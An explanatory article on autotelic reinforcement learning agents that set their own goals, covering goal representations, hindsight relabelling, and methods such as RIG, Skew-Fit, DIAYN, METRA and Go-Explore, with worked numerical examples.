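# Autotelic reinforcement learning agents: how machines set their own goals and how a teacher can widen them

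## What is an autotelic agent, and how does it learn?

An autotelic agent is a learning system that chooses its own goals, practises them, and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The idea comes from developmental robotics, a field that uses robots to model how children's abilities develop. Most current versions use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer places the agent in an environment, such as a simulated table with blocks, without assigning it a task, and hopes that after enough practice it can do many different things there on purpose.

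### Reinforcement learning with the reward taken out

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at a given moment, such as the position on a chessboard, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives a number, the reward, for each step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps the current state to an action. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 five steps away adds only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the total.

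Many algorithms learn the policy indirectly. For each state and action, they estimate how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes that action and acts well from then on. This estimate is the action's value, and the policy is to take the action with the highest value.

A reinforcement learning problem can be written as a Markov decision process $\{S, A, T, \rho_0, R\}$, consisting of states, actions, a transition function, a distribution of starting states, and a reward function. An engineer normally writes $R$. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) points out that the agent never has access to this function. It only receives the rewards for the steps it takes.

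An autotelic agent acts in the same environment, but without the reward function $R$. The remaining elements, $\{S, A, T, \rho_0\}$, determine what can happen but not what should happen, so the agent has to supply its own reward function for each goal. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) defines an autotelic agent as a goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agent that can choose which goal to pursue in an environment without rewards.

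### Where the word comes from

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers and surgeons who devoted themselves to demanding work, often without reward in money or status. He called such activities autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). The chapter *Autotelic Personality* quotes him defining an autotelic activity as one people do for its own sake, because experiencing it is the main goal. He used the term flow for the absorbed enjoyment that often comes with these activities, and traced it to a balance between challenge and skill. People become anxious when an activity is too hard for their skill and bored when it is too easy. The balance never lasts, because practice raises skill and an activity that was once hard becomes dull.

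Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher in Brussels and at Sony's Paris laboratory, turned this into a design for robots in 2004 and called it the autotelic principle. In *The Architecture of Flow*, he contrasted it with learning by reward and punishment, where a trainer decides which behaviour to reinforce and the learner may gradually adopt the trainer's values. He complained that the artificial agents of the time had no overall motivation. Many only reacted to their surroundings, and where they developed at all, designers steered the process with prepared data and reward functions. An autotelic agent would track its own skill over long periods, estimate how hard the present situation is, and raise or lower the challenge to match. It would sometimes prefer a less useful action because that action improves the balance between challenge and skill. Steels also found that his agents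 had to disrupt their own challenge levels now and then, or they settled into a local optimum and missed higher ones.

A later experiment shows how simple the mechanism can be. In *The Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial Language Emergence*, Cornudella, Poibeau and van Trijp (2016) had simulated agents invent a shared vocabulary for colours by playing a guessing game in pairs. The game had three levels of difficulty: one colour word alone, a colour word with a grade (as in "greenish"), and two colours combined with a grade (as in "very dark green"). Each agent kept a confidence value between 0 and 1 for its current level. A success added 0.005, and a failure subtracted 0.02, less a correction of up to 0.015 for the agent's individual competence. Climbing from 0 to 1 therefore took 200 successes without a failure, and one failure could cancel four successes. A confidence of 1 counted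 as boredom and moved the agent to a harder level, while a confidence that stayed at 0 counted as anxiety and moved it to an easier one. The agents decided when to change level, but the experimenters had defined the three levels in advance.

Also in 2004, Oudeyer's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* described a robot with a related drive to seek situations that maximise its learning progress. Later work in this line developed intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes, systems that explore the world by setting their own goals. Colas's thesis, *Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, applied that framework to reinforcement learning, and the survey gave the resulting agents their current definition. The meaning of "autotelic" thus shifted from Steels's agent, which adjusts the difficulty of an activity, to the survey's agent, which has explicit goals and may have to learn what they are.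 *Is this machine playing?* (2026) follows the newer usage and reserves "autotelic" and its near-synonyms for agents that "generate, select, and practice their own goals".

### What counts as a goal

The survey starts from a definition in psychology by Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, for whom a goal is a mental representation of some future object that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. To carry this over to a machine, Colas and colleagues require two things: the agent must have a compact way to represent the goal, and it must be able to assess its progress towards it. A goal is therefore a pair

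$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

where $z_g$ is the goal embedding, a short code that stands for the goal, and $R_g$ is the achievement function, which scores how far the agent has achieved it. In a robot-arm task $z_g$ might be the three coordinates of the spot where a box should end up, and $R_g$ might return 1 if the box lies within 7 centimetres of that spot and 0 otherwise. It could also return a graded score that rises as the box gets closer. Goals can be much looser than a point in space. "Grow any blue object" is a goal in one of the environments that the survey covers, and many different states satisfy it.

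An agent with many goals does not need a separate scoring program for each. One achievement function $R_G(\cdot \mid z_g)$ can take the embedding as an extra input and score any situation against any goal. The policy gets the same treatment. A goal-conditioned policy

$$\Pi : S \times Z_G \rightarrow A$$

takes the current state and the embedding of the current goal and returns an action, so the same robot in front of the same box will push left under one goal and right under another. The survey calls the combination of a goal and the policy for reaching it a skill. After training, the goals together with the policy form a repertoire of skills, and a person can call on any of them by feeding in the right embedding.

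### Curiosity, obedience and choosing goals

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own satisfaction, and extrinsic when they do it for an outside payoff. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other to get a good grade. Machine versions of intrinsic motivation fall into two families, which go back to a typology that Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan drew up in 2007.

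In knowledge-based motivation, which concerns prediction, the agent compares what it experiences with what it knew or expected, and its reward depends on novelty, surprise, or how much a prediction has improved. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarizes the emphasis as how much the agent "knows". Competence-based motivation concerns control, and the agent is rewarded for reaching goals it has set itself.

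A robot that is rewarded for surprise may knock over a tower of blocks repeatedly until it can predict the fall. The reward then fades, and the robot moves on to something else. It never had "tower on the floor" as a goal, and nobody can ask it for that outcome later. A robot with competence-based motivation could adopt the fallen tower as a goal, practise until it succeeds reliably, and keep the skill. This is why researchers have mostly used knowledge-based rewards, such as surprise, as a supplement in ordinary tasks where the engineer's own reward is rare, and competence-based rewards to build repertoires of skills where there is no task. Autotelic agents belong to the competence-based family.

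Autotelic agents also differ from agents that merely accept goals. A robot that moves a block wherever its operator says may have the same goal-conditioned policy, but the operator picks the goals, and an engineer has provided the function that rewards the robot for reaching them.

| Kind of agent | Does it represent goals? | Who picks the goal? | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven (knowledge-based) | No | Nobody | The agent's own predictions or the novelty of what it meets |
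| Instruction-following | Yes | An experimenter or user | A function the experimenter supplies |
| Autotelic | Yes | The agent | An achievement function inside the agent |

The border between the last two rows depends on what counts as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that many instruction-following systems become autotelic if the program that samples their training goals is included. They apply this to Agent57, a game-playing algorithm that selects, at the start of each episode, how to weigh its intrinsic reward against the game's score. Its developers never spoke of goals, but Colas and colleagues treat the weighting as a goal embedding and call the algorithm autotelic when the selection mechanism is counted as part of it. Used this broadly, the word describes how a system's parts are arranged, and whether the goals are the agent's own in any fuller sense is a separate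 question.

### The learning loop

The survey gives one general procedure for agents of this kind. Each pass through it runs as follows.

1. The agent observes its starting state.
2. Its selection rule samples a goal from the goal space, possibly taking the starting state into account.
3. The agent acts under its goal-conditioned policy with that goal as input, and it stores every transition (state, action, next state) in memory.
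4. It draws a batch of old transitions from memory and attaches goals to them, which need not be the goals it was pursuing at the time. This is hindsight relabelling.
5. It computes a reward for each transition with its own achievement function.
6. It updates the policy on these transitions with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
7. It updates its goal representations, its achievement function and its selection rule, if it is the sort of agent that learns them.

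The memory in step 3 holds no rewards. The agent has its own achievement function, so it can compute rewards later, any number of times, and relabelling depends on this ability.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains relabelling with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner that can vary its goals can store it as a success at that other goal. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. The only technical requirement is an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

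### A small example with numbers

For example, an agent might start in the corner cell (1,1) of a five-by-five grid, pick cell (4,3) as its goal, and have five moves to reach it. The achievement function returns 1 when the agent enters the goal cell and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent moves at random, and only 10 of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves end on the goal cell, so it misses about 99 times in 100.

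Suppose it goes right, up, up, right, up, and finishes in (3,4). All its value estimates start at 0, and it updates them by the usual rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value in the next cell − old value)

For the original goal, every reward and every next value is 0, so every update is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the attempt. The agent then relabels the attempt with the cell it actually reached as its goal.

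| Move | From → to | Reward if the goal is (4,3) | Reward if the goal is (3,4) | Value for goal (3,4) after many replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1,1) → (2,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Up | (2,1) → (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Up | (2,2) → (2,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right | (2,3) → (3,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Up | (3,3) → (3,4) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

On the first replay, only the last move's value changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second, the value of the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the last move's value rises to 0.75. The values spread backwards one move per replay until they settle at the figures in the right-hand column. The agent can now walk from the corner to (3,4) whenever it chooses that goal.

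Learning to reach (3,4) can also help the agent reach (4,3), the goal it missed, if it uses a neural network that takes the goal as an input. Neighbouring cells are similar inputs, so what the network learns about one tends to carry over to the other. If the agent kept a separate table of values for each goal, what it learned would apply only to (3,4). The agent can also relabel the attempt with cells it passed through, such as (3,3), which is next to (4,3).

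### How well relabelling works

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a puzzle with the same structure as the grid. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target string. The agent received a reward of −1 for every step short of the target and 0 on reaching it. A standard deep learning agent solved strings of up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily solved strings of up to 50. Better exploration alone would not have closed that gap, because even a 40-bit string has about a trillion possible states.

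The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a spot on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of them. Adding a bonus for novel states, which is a knowledge-based motivation, led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. Relabelling helped even when the researchers cared about only one fixed target, though training was faster when they varied the goals. Rewards based on distance to the target, a common way to guide a learner, failed on every task with or without relabelling. The paper suggests this is partly because such rewards penalise clumsy early pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

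Replacement goals worked best when they were states the arm reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight per transition, and worst when they were random states from the whole of training. To make the lifting task easier to learn, the team began half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in five out of five after the team retrained it with noise in its observations. The experimenters' program sampled the target positions throughout, so the study is evidence about how an agent can learn many goals, but not about how it should choose them.

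A simpler family of methods drops the rewards and has the agent imitate its relabelled attempts. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that the agent then doesn't learn which actions failed to reach the original goal. In the grid, pure imitation would record that "up" from (3,3) is right for reaching (3,4), but not that it was wrong for reaching (4,3). Andrychowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by storing each attempt under its original goal as well.

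Hindsight relabelling is still the common method in 2026. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When such a model fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with whatever task the robot did accomplish and trains the model on it, so that what it learns carries over to the original task.

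Relabelling with one or a few goals still wastes information. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who passes the dentist and a road to the gym while walking to the supermarket. The walk is a success for "go to the dentist", a useful partial attempt for "go to the gym" and a failure for "go to the office". An ideal learner would use it for all of these goals, but copying every transition once per goal multiplies the computation by the number of goals. Matthews and colleagues built a network that outputs values for every goal at once. They tested it in Craftax, a game world that generates fresh terrain each time, with 512 goals ranging from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. The network ran only 34 per cent slower than learning about a single goal, and 264 times faster than relabelling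 every transition 512 times.

The all-goals network made progress on many hard goals where the usual methods learned little, but it often did worse on easy ones, probably because it has to serve all 512 goals and cannot specialize in the current one. Running it alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network solved this. For example, the all-goals network found a rough solution early for collecting a piece of coal. The ordinary network, which never learned this goal when trained alone, used those first successes to learn a strong policy. The method needs a finite list of goals small enough to fit in the network's output. This restricts autotelic agents, which may need to add goals during training. Matthews and colleagues leave that to future work.

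### Four things to learn about goals

An instruction-following agent has to learn one thing, its goal-conditioned policy. Colas and colleagues list four further learning problems that an autotelic agent may face, all of them to do with the goals themselves:

- the embeddings, or how to encode each goal compactly;
- the extent of the goal space, or which codes stand for valid goals (the survey calls this the support of the goal distribution);
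- the achievement function, or how to tell whether a goal has been reached;
- the selection rule, or how to pick the next goal.

Only the selection rule is required. The survey applies the term autotelic to "any architecture where the agent selects its own goals", and in a simple one an engineer can supply the other three parts. The agent in the grid qualifies if it chooses its own target cells, even though someone else numbered the cells and wrote the rule that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

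Other passages of the survey define autotelic agents more strictly. Its list of definitions says that they generate their own goals and learning signals, and its abstract adds that they learn to represent goals. We can reconcile these definitions by treating the minimal one as an entry requirement and the four problems as a scale. The survey does roughly this when it describes architectures as more advanced the more of the four problems they tackle. It also acknowledges that sampling goals from a bounded, predefined space does not fully solve the problem of acquiring an open-ended set of skills. Readers can infer little from the label alone about how far an agent can go, so they should check which of the four problems a new "autotelic" system learns to solve and which its designer solved by hand.

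### Testing an agent that has no task

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents are easy to evaluate because the reward function used to train them can also be used to score them. An autotelic agent has no such standard, and the things it might learn can be too many for any experimenter to list. Colas and colleagues compare this problem to evaluating image generators and recommend several partial measures.

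The simplest measure is coverage, the share of possible situations that the agent has visited. In a maze, this can be the fraction of the floor it has reached, or the entropy of its positions, which is high when it spreads its time evenly. Coverage is easy to compute and doesn't require defining any goals, but an agent can wander everywhere without being able to return to any particular place. Some researchers therefore count only interactions they find interesting, such as those with objects, and acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

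Held-out goals test control more directly. The experimenter prevents the agent from training on some goals, then measures its success on them at the end. This shows whether skills generalise, though it favours agents that happen to pursue the kinds of goals the experimenter considers relevant.

In a transfer test, the agent first explores freely and then trains on a task it did not set itself. Researchers compare its learning speed and final score with those of an agent that trained only on that task. The survey warns against treating preparation for a later task as the purpose of the exploration, since children's play does not aim at any specific later task either.

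The exploration benchmark *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent explores to reach a given goal, but not whether it can set its own. It gives the agent a target structure made of blocks, and the agent has to work out by experiment how to build it with a robot arm. One of the 51 structures is a T made of a single block with two on top, which falls over unless the agent turns the bottom block by about 45 degrees so that its diagonal supports the other two. Three language models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did well on the easy structures, but the best of the agents built on them solved only two of the 27 hard ones. On the T, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the same failing placement and then concluded that the task was impossible. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results reflect the models of early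 2026.

Diversity of skills is the hardest quality to measure, because someone has to decide which differences between skills matter. For example, a robot that can push a block to a thousand spots can reach a thousand goals but arguably has only one skill. To help assess diversity, researchers look inside the agent to see whether the goals it generates go beyond what it has already seen, and in what order it masters them. They also add impossible goals, goals that depend on chance, and objects the agent cannot control, to see whether it wastes practice on them. Colas and colleagues would ultimately like people to set goals for a trained agent and look for what it does well. They accept that this is subjective, and keep the numerical measures for comparing methods.

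## Where do goals come from when nobody lists them?

The agent on the five-by-five grid chose among 25 cells that someone had numbered for it. A robot that looks at a kitchen through a camera has no such list of goals. The designer can write the robot's goal embeddings and achievement function by hand or have the robot learn them from what it sees.

### What a goal can look like

In many systems a goal is a target value for some feature of the state, like the box's position in the robot-arm task. A function $\varphi$ extracts the feature from the state $s$, and the achievement function compares it with the goal embedding $z_g$:

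$$R_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. For a graded reward, the designer can use the negative distance itself.

A goal can also be an image, such as a photograph of an open door that someone shows the robot. Here $\varphi$ is a neural network that compresses images into short codes, and the achievement function compares the code of the current camera image with the code of the goal image.

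Many goals cover a range of states rather than a single point. Many different arrangements satisfy "put the cylinder in the drawer", an example from Colas and colleagues, so the achievement function has to be a classifier that returns yes or no for a scene. Designers can write such conditions as logical formulas. Stooke and colleagues (2021), for instance, built a large goal space for simulated worlds by applying a few relations (near, on, seeing, holding) and their negations to objects, players and floors. Conditions can also be written as sentences or as relations between blocks.

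A goal can also be a balance between several objectives, each with its own reward function $R_i$:

$$R_g(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s)$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are the embedding. A game-playing agent might put 0.8 on the score and 0.2 on novelty in one episode, and reverse them in the next. The agent can do better or worse at such a goal but never complete it. If every goal sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, the goal space is a set of separate objectives.

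### Learning goals from camera images

A robot can collect thousands of images without anyone labelling them, so images are an obvious source for learning a goal space. Raw pixels are hard to use directly, though. The agent cannot pick a goal by choosing pixels at random, because almost every such image is meaningless noise. Comparing images pixel by pixel is also a poor way to measure progress. Once a puck is more than its own width away from its goal position, moving it farther away changes no more pixels, so the measured error is the same whether the puck missed by a little or a lot.

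*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) dealt with both problems with a variational autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code. Training penalises poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible scene. The agent can use the draw as a goal.

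Their method, called RIG, works as follows.

1. The robot moves about at random and stores camera images, 10,000 of them for most of the simulated tasks.
2. The autoencoder learns to compress these images, and the program fits a bell curve to the resulting codes.
3. At the start of each attempt, the agent draws a code $z_g$ from this curve as its goal.
4. The goal-conditioned policy acts on the code $z$ of the current image, and the reward is the negative distance $-\lVert z - z_g \rVert$.
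5. When the agent learns from memory, it relabels its transitions. Half of the new goals are scenes that came later in the same attempt, and half are fresh draws from the curve.
6. From time to time, the autoencoder trains again on the images that the agent has gathered since.

In simulation, RIG performed nearly as well as a version of the agent that was given the objects' true positions. It did better on a task with two pucks, probably because the other version got stuck in local optima of the reward computed from those positions. When Nair and colleagues tested RIG on a real robot arm, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 centimetres from the goal over 15 pushes, compared with 14.9 centimetres for hindsight relabelling with pixel comparison. The arm learned a simpler reaching task in about an hour. Using images also meant that the designers didn't have to decide how many objects a state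 should list. A simulated robot that had always trained with two pucks did just as well in tests with two, one or none.

### Why familiar scenes crowd out rare ones

RIG draws its goals from a model of what it has already seen, which creates a feedback loop. The agent practises reaching common scenes, stores more images of them, and fits its model to those images. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) examined the goals that such models proposed in three simulated tasks. In these goals, the door was always closed, the puck was often in its starting position, and the object to be lifted was always in the same place.

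Their remedy is to refit the model to a reweighted version of the agent's memory in which rare scenes count for more. If $q(s)$ is the probability that the current model assigns to a stored scene $s$, that scene receives the weight

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0$$

and the program divides all the weights by their sum to get sampling probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = -1$ and an accurate model, the reweighting cancels the imbalance completely.

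Suppose a robot has stored 100 images: 90 of a closed door, nine of a door ajar and one of a door wide open. The model treats each position as a single scene and gives the three scenes probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. With $\alpha = -1$, each closed-door image gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while the one wide-open image gets 1/0.01 = 100. The weights of the 90 closed-door images add up to 100, as do those of the nine images of the door ajar, so each position makes up a third of the new goals.

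| $\alpha$ | Closed | Ajar | Wide open | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 bits |
| −0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1.12 bits |
| −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |

The maximum entropy for three options is 1.58 bits. A reweighting value between 0 and −1 is the cautious choice, because the model's estimates for rare scenes are unreliable and strong reweighting magnifies their errors. But −1 worked well in the experiments.

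Pong and colleagues derive the method from a single objective, the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the state $S$ in which the agent ends up:

$$I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

The first term is the entropy of the goals, which grows as the agent sets more varied ones. The second is the uncertainty about which goal the agent was pursuing, given where it ended up, and it falls to zero when the agent reliably reaches its goals. Ordinary goal-conditioned learning reduces the second term, and Skew-Fit also increases the first. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated reweighting and refitting leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even though nobody tells the agent which states are valid.

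The researchers then trained a real robot arm to open a door, with no outside reward and no goals set by a person. With RIG alone, the arm started opening the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half. In a simulated labyrinth, a four-legged robot made significant progress with Skew-Fit but not with any of the five other methods. Most of the other methods that chose goals set them near the robot's starting point.

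Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, keep this idea but change how the program computes the weights. Weights computed separately for each image can jump abruptly as new images arrive, so they train a second neural network to give more weight to images that the autoencoder models badly, with a penalty for straying too far from the real data. Similar images then get similar weights. Without that network, the best weight for an image is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is $-\log q(s)$, this equals $q(s)^{-1/\lambda}$, which is the Skew-Fit formula with $\alpha = -1/\lambda$. The new method covered more of the space in mazes and in robot tasks with walls to get around. It also made separate exploration rules unnecessary, because plain draws from the retrained autoencoder were varied enough.

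### Skills that a second network can tell apart

An agent can also build a repertoire without any target scenes. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, give it a fixed number of blank slots, one per skill, and a reward for making the skills distinguishable. At the start of each episode the agent draws a slot number $z$ at random and keeps it throughout. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that the agent is using skill $z$. The reward is

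$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that slot. With six skills, $p(z)$ is 1/6. A state that leaves the discriminator at chance level earns 0, one that gives it 50 per cent confidence in the right skill earns log 3, or 1.10, and one that makes it certain earns log 6, or 1.79. If it puts only 5 per cent on the right skill, the reward is −1.20. The agent and the discriminator improve together, as the skills move into different parts of the environment and become easier to identify. The discriminator thus serves as a learned achievement function.

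The full objective of the method, known as DIAYN, has three terms:

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

$Z$ stands for the skill and $A$ for the action. On the left, the first term rewards skills that lead to different states. The second favours varied actions, and the third penalises skills that differ only in their actions, since an observer could not see actions that change nothing in the world. The terms on the right favour drawing skills uniformly, making the skill identifiable from the state, and having each skill otherwise act as randomly as possible. This randomness pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another would drift into states where the discriminator confuses the two.

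Apart from the action term, this is the quantity Skew-Fit is based on, with a slot number in place of a target image. Colas and colleagues therefore count such methods as complete autotelic algorithms, though the people who invented them rarely mention goals.

In simulation, DIAYN trained a two-legged "half cheetah" to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. In several benchmark environments, one of the skills solved the official task, even though the agent had never received that task's reward. Drawing skills uniformly was important. An earlier method that also learned how often to use each skill soon ended up training only a handful, because the skills that were already diverse got most of the training.

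Someone using a DIAYN agent cannot ask for a particular outcome and has to try out skill number 17 to learn what it does. An agent trained with Skew-Fit, by contrast, accepts a photograph of the desired scene. DIAYN's skills can also differ in trivial ways, since a sharp discriminator could tell apart six slightly different poses at the starting point. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that rewarding skills for being distinguishable gives no incentive to explore further, and that methods based on this objective often learn "static" skills that cover little ground.

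### What later work has kept and replaced

RIG and DIAYN date from 2018, and Skew-Fit from 2019. Robotics papers still use the discriminator's objective. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes mutual information between skills and behaviour as the typical form of intrinsic motivation in the field. But it now has a rival, which *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) presents alongside DIAYN. *METRA* (2023) rewards the agent at each step for moving in the direction that its skill prescribes:

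$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned map of the states and $z$ is a direction on that map. Two states one step apart in the world can be at most one unit apart on the map. The rewards of an episode add up to the distance covered in direction $z$, so the agent gets no reward for a distinctive pose at the starting point and has to reach states many steps away. METRA was the first method of its kind to learn locomotion from camera images for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots.

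Temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, is also used to represent goals. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. In theory, this leaves out anything in the image that doesn't affect how to reach the goal. It improved results across 20 tasks. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) uses temporal distance to judge progress. If the robot takes five steps and the estimated distance to the goal falls from 20 steps to 16, it has made only four steps of progress, so that stretch of behaviour counts for less than a direct route would.

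Better distances may matter less than this work assumes. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, computed the exact distances in simulated mazes and gave them to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Across five tasks with one algorithm, these agents succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent with learned distances. When the researchers corrupted the distances until far-off goals appeared in reverse order, success in a large maze fell by only about five or six percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A richer encoding of the agent's own position raised success in the same maze from 32 to 84 per cent. These agents received coordinates, so the result may not apply to agents that rely on cameras, where a good encoding must first separate relevant from irrelevant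 information.

Another line of work drops the autoencoder. In contrastive reinforcement learning, networks learn to distinguish the states that followed a given action from states in other attempts, and their score estimates how likely the action is to lead to a given goal. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, made these networks far deeper than the usual four layers or so, and performance rose between twofold and fiftyfold, often jumping at a particular depth. With four layers, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. However, the experimenters defined the distribution that the goals came from.

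An agent can explore well without inventing its own goals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), a simulated robot was given one picture of a block in the left-hand bin as its goal, and no reward. It learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to grip it, before it had ever put the block in the bin. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. At first the network gives all states similar codes, so every state looks a little like the goal. When the agent visits a region and does not find the goal there, training makes that region's codes less like the goal's, and the agent moves on. Once it reaches the goal, the states along the successful path become more goal-like, and it settles on that route. The same pattern appeared in a simple version without neural networks. This method can replace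 self-chosen goals as a means of exploring, but a person still has to pick the goal, and the method does not help the agent find what else might be worth learning.

Most of these advances concern how agents reach goals. Research on how agents generate goals continues on a smaller scale. Examples include the reweighted autoencoder of Castanet and colleagues and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which trains agents on self-generated goals so that they adapt faster to new tasks.

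### Getting beyond what the agent has met

According to Colas and colleagues, agents that sample goals from past experience, or from a model of it, can only choose goals within the convex hull of those they have already encountered, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them. A robot that has seen a block at the left and right edges of a table may imagine it in the middle, but will not imagine it on a shelf. They consider this a drastic limit on discovering new behaviour.

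The boundary can move, though. Pong and colleagues tested Skew-Fit in a simulated space of four rooms, 11 units wide, where the agent missed its targets by about 0.06 units. Some of these misses landed just outside the area it already knew, and reweighting turned them into the next goals. The agent eventually covered all four rooms, whereas without reweighting its goals stayed near the start. This expansion depends on accidents that happen reasonably often. In the lifting task, the robot began to practise lifting only after it had picked the object up a few times by chance. Without those chance lifts, reweighting would have had nothing to amplify.

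A more deliberate approach is to return to a rare state and explore from there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that curiosity-driven agents fail at hard games for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent uses up the novelty along one path, wanders off to another area, and has no incentive to return to where it stopped. In derailment, the agent tries to return, but the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course. If a route needs 100 exact moves and the agent makes a random mistake on 5 per cent of moves, it completes the route on only about 0.6 per cent of its attempts.

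Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and the routes that led to them. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grid of coarse grey levels and treats screens that look the same at this resolution as one "cell". It picks a cell, favouring rarely visited or otherwise promising ones, returns there without random actions, and then explores at random. It adds new cells and better routes to the archive. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier curiosity-driven methods.

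The original version could return to a cell by resetting the game to a saved state, which a robot cannot do. It then needed a second phase, in which a network learned by imitation to play the discovered routes reliably when the game was less predictable. A goal-conditioned policy can replace the reset by treating the stored state as a goal. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) does this and then explores with a policy learned from demonstrations. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent first travels to the edge of known territory and then heads for its main goal. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) applies the scheme to agents built on language models. All three use it to solve an externally set task, so they show that the exploration method is still in use but not that it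 produces a broad repertoire.

Reaching more states does not ensure that any of them matter to people. An autoencoder encodes whatever helps it reconstruct an image, so a robot beside a window could fill much of its goal space with patches of sunlight that it cannot move. Some researchers therefore steer the choice of goals towards things the agent can control. This excludes the sunlight, but it would still allow many goals that are useless to people, such as arbitrary positions of the robot's own elbow.

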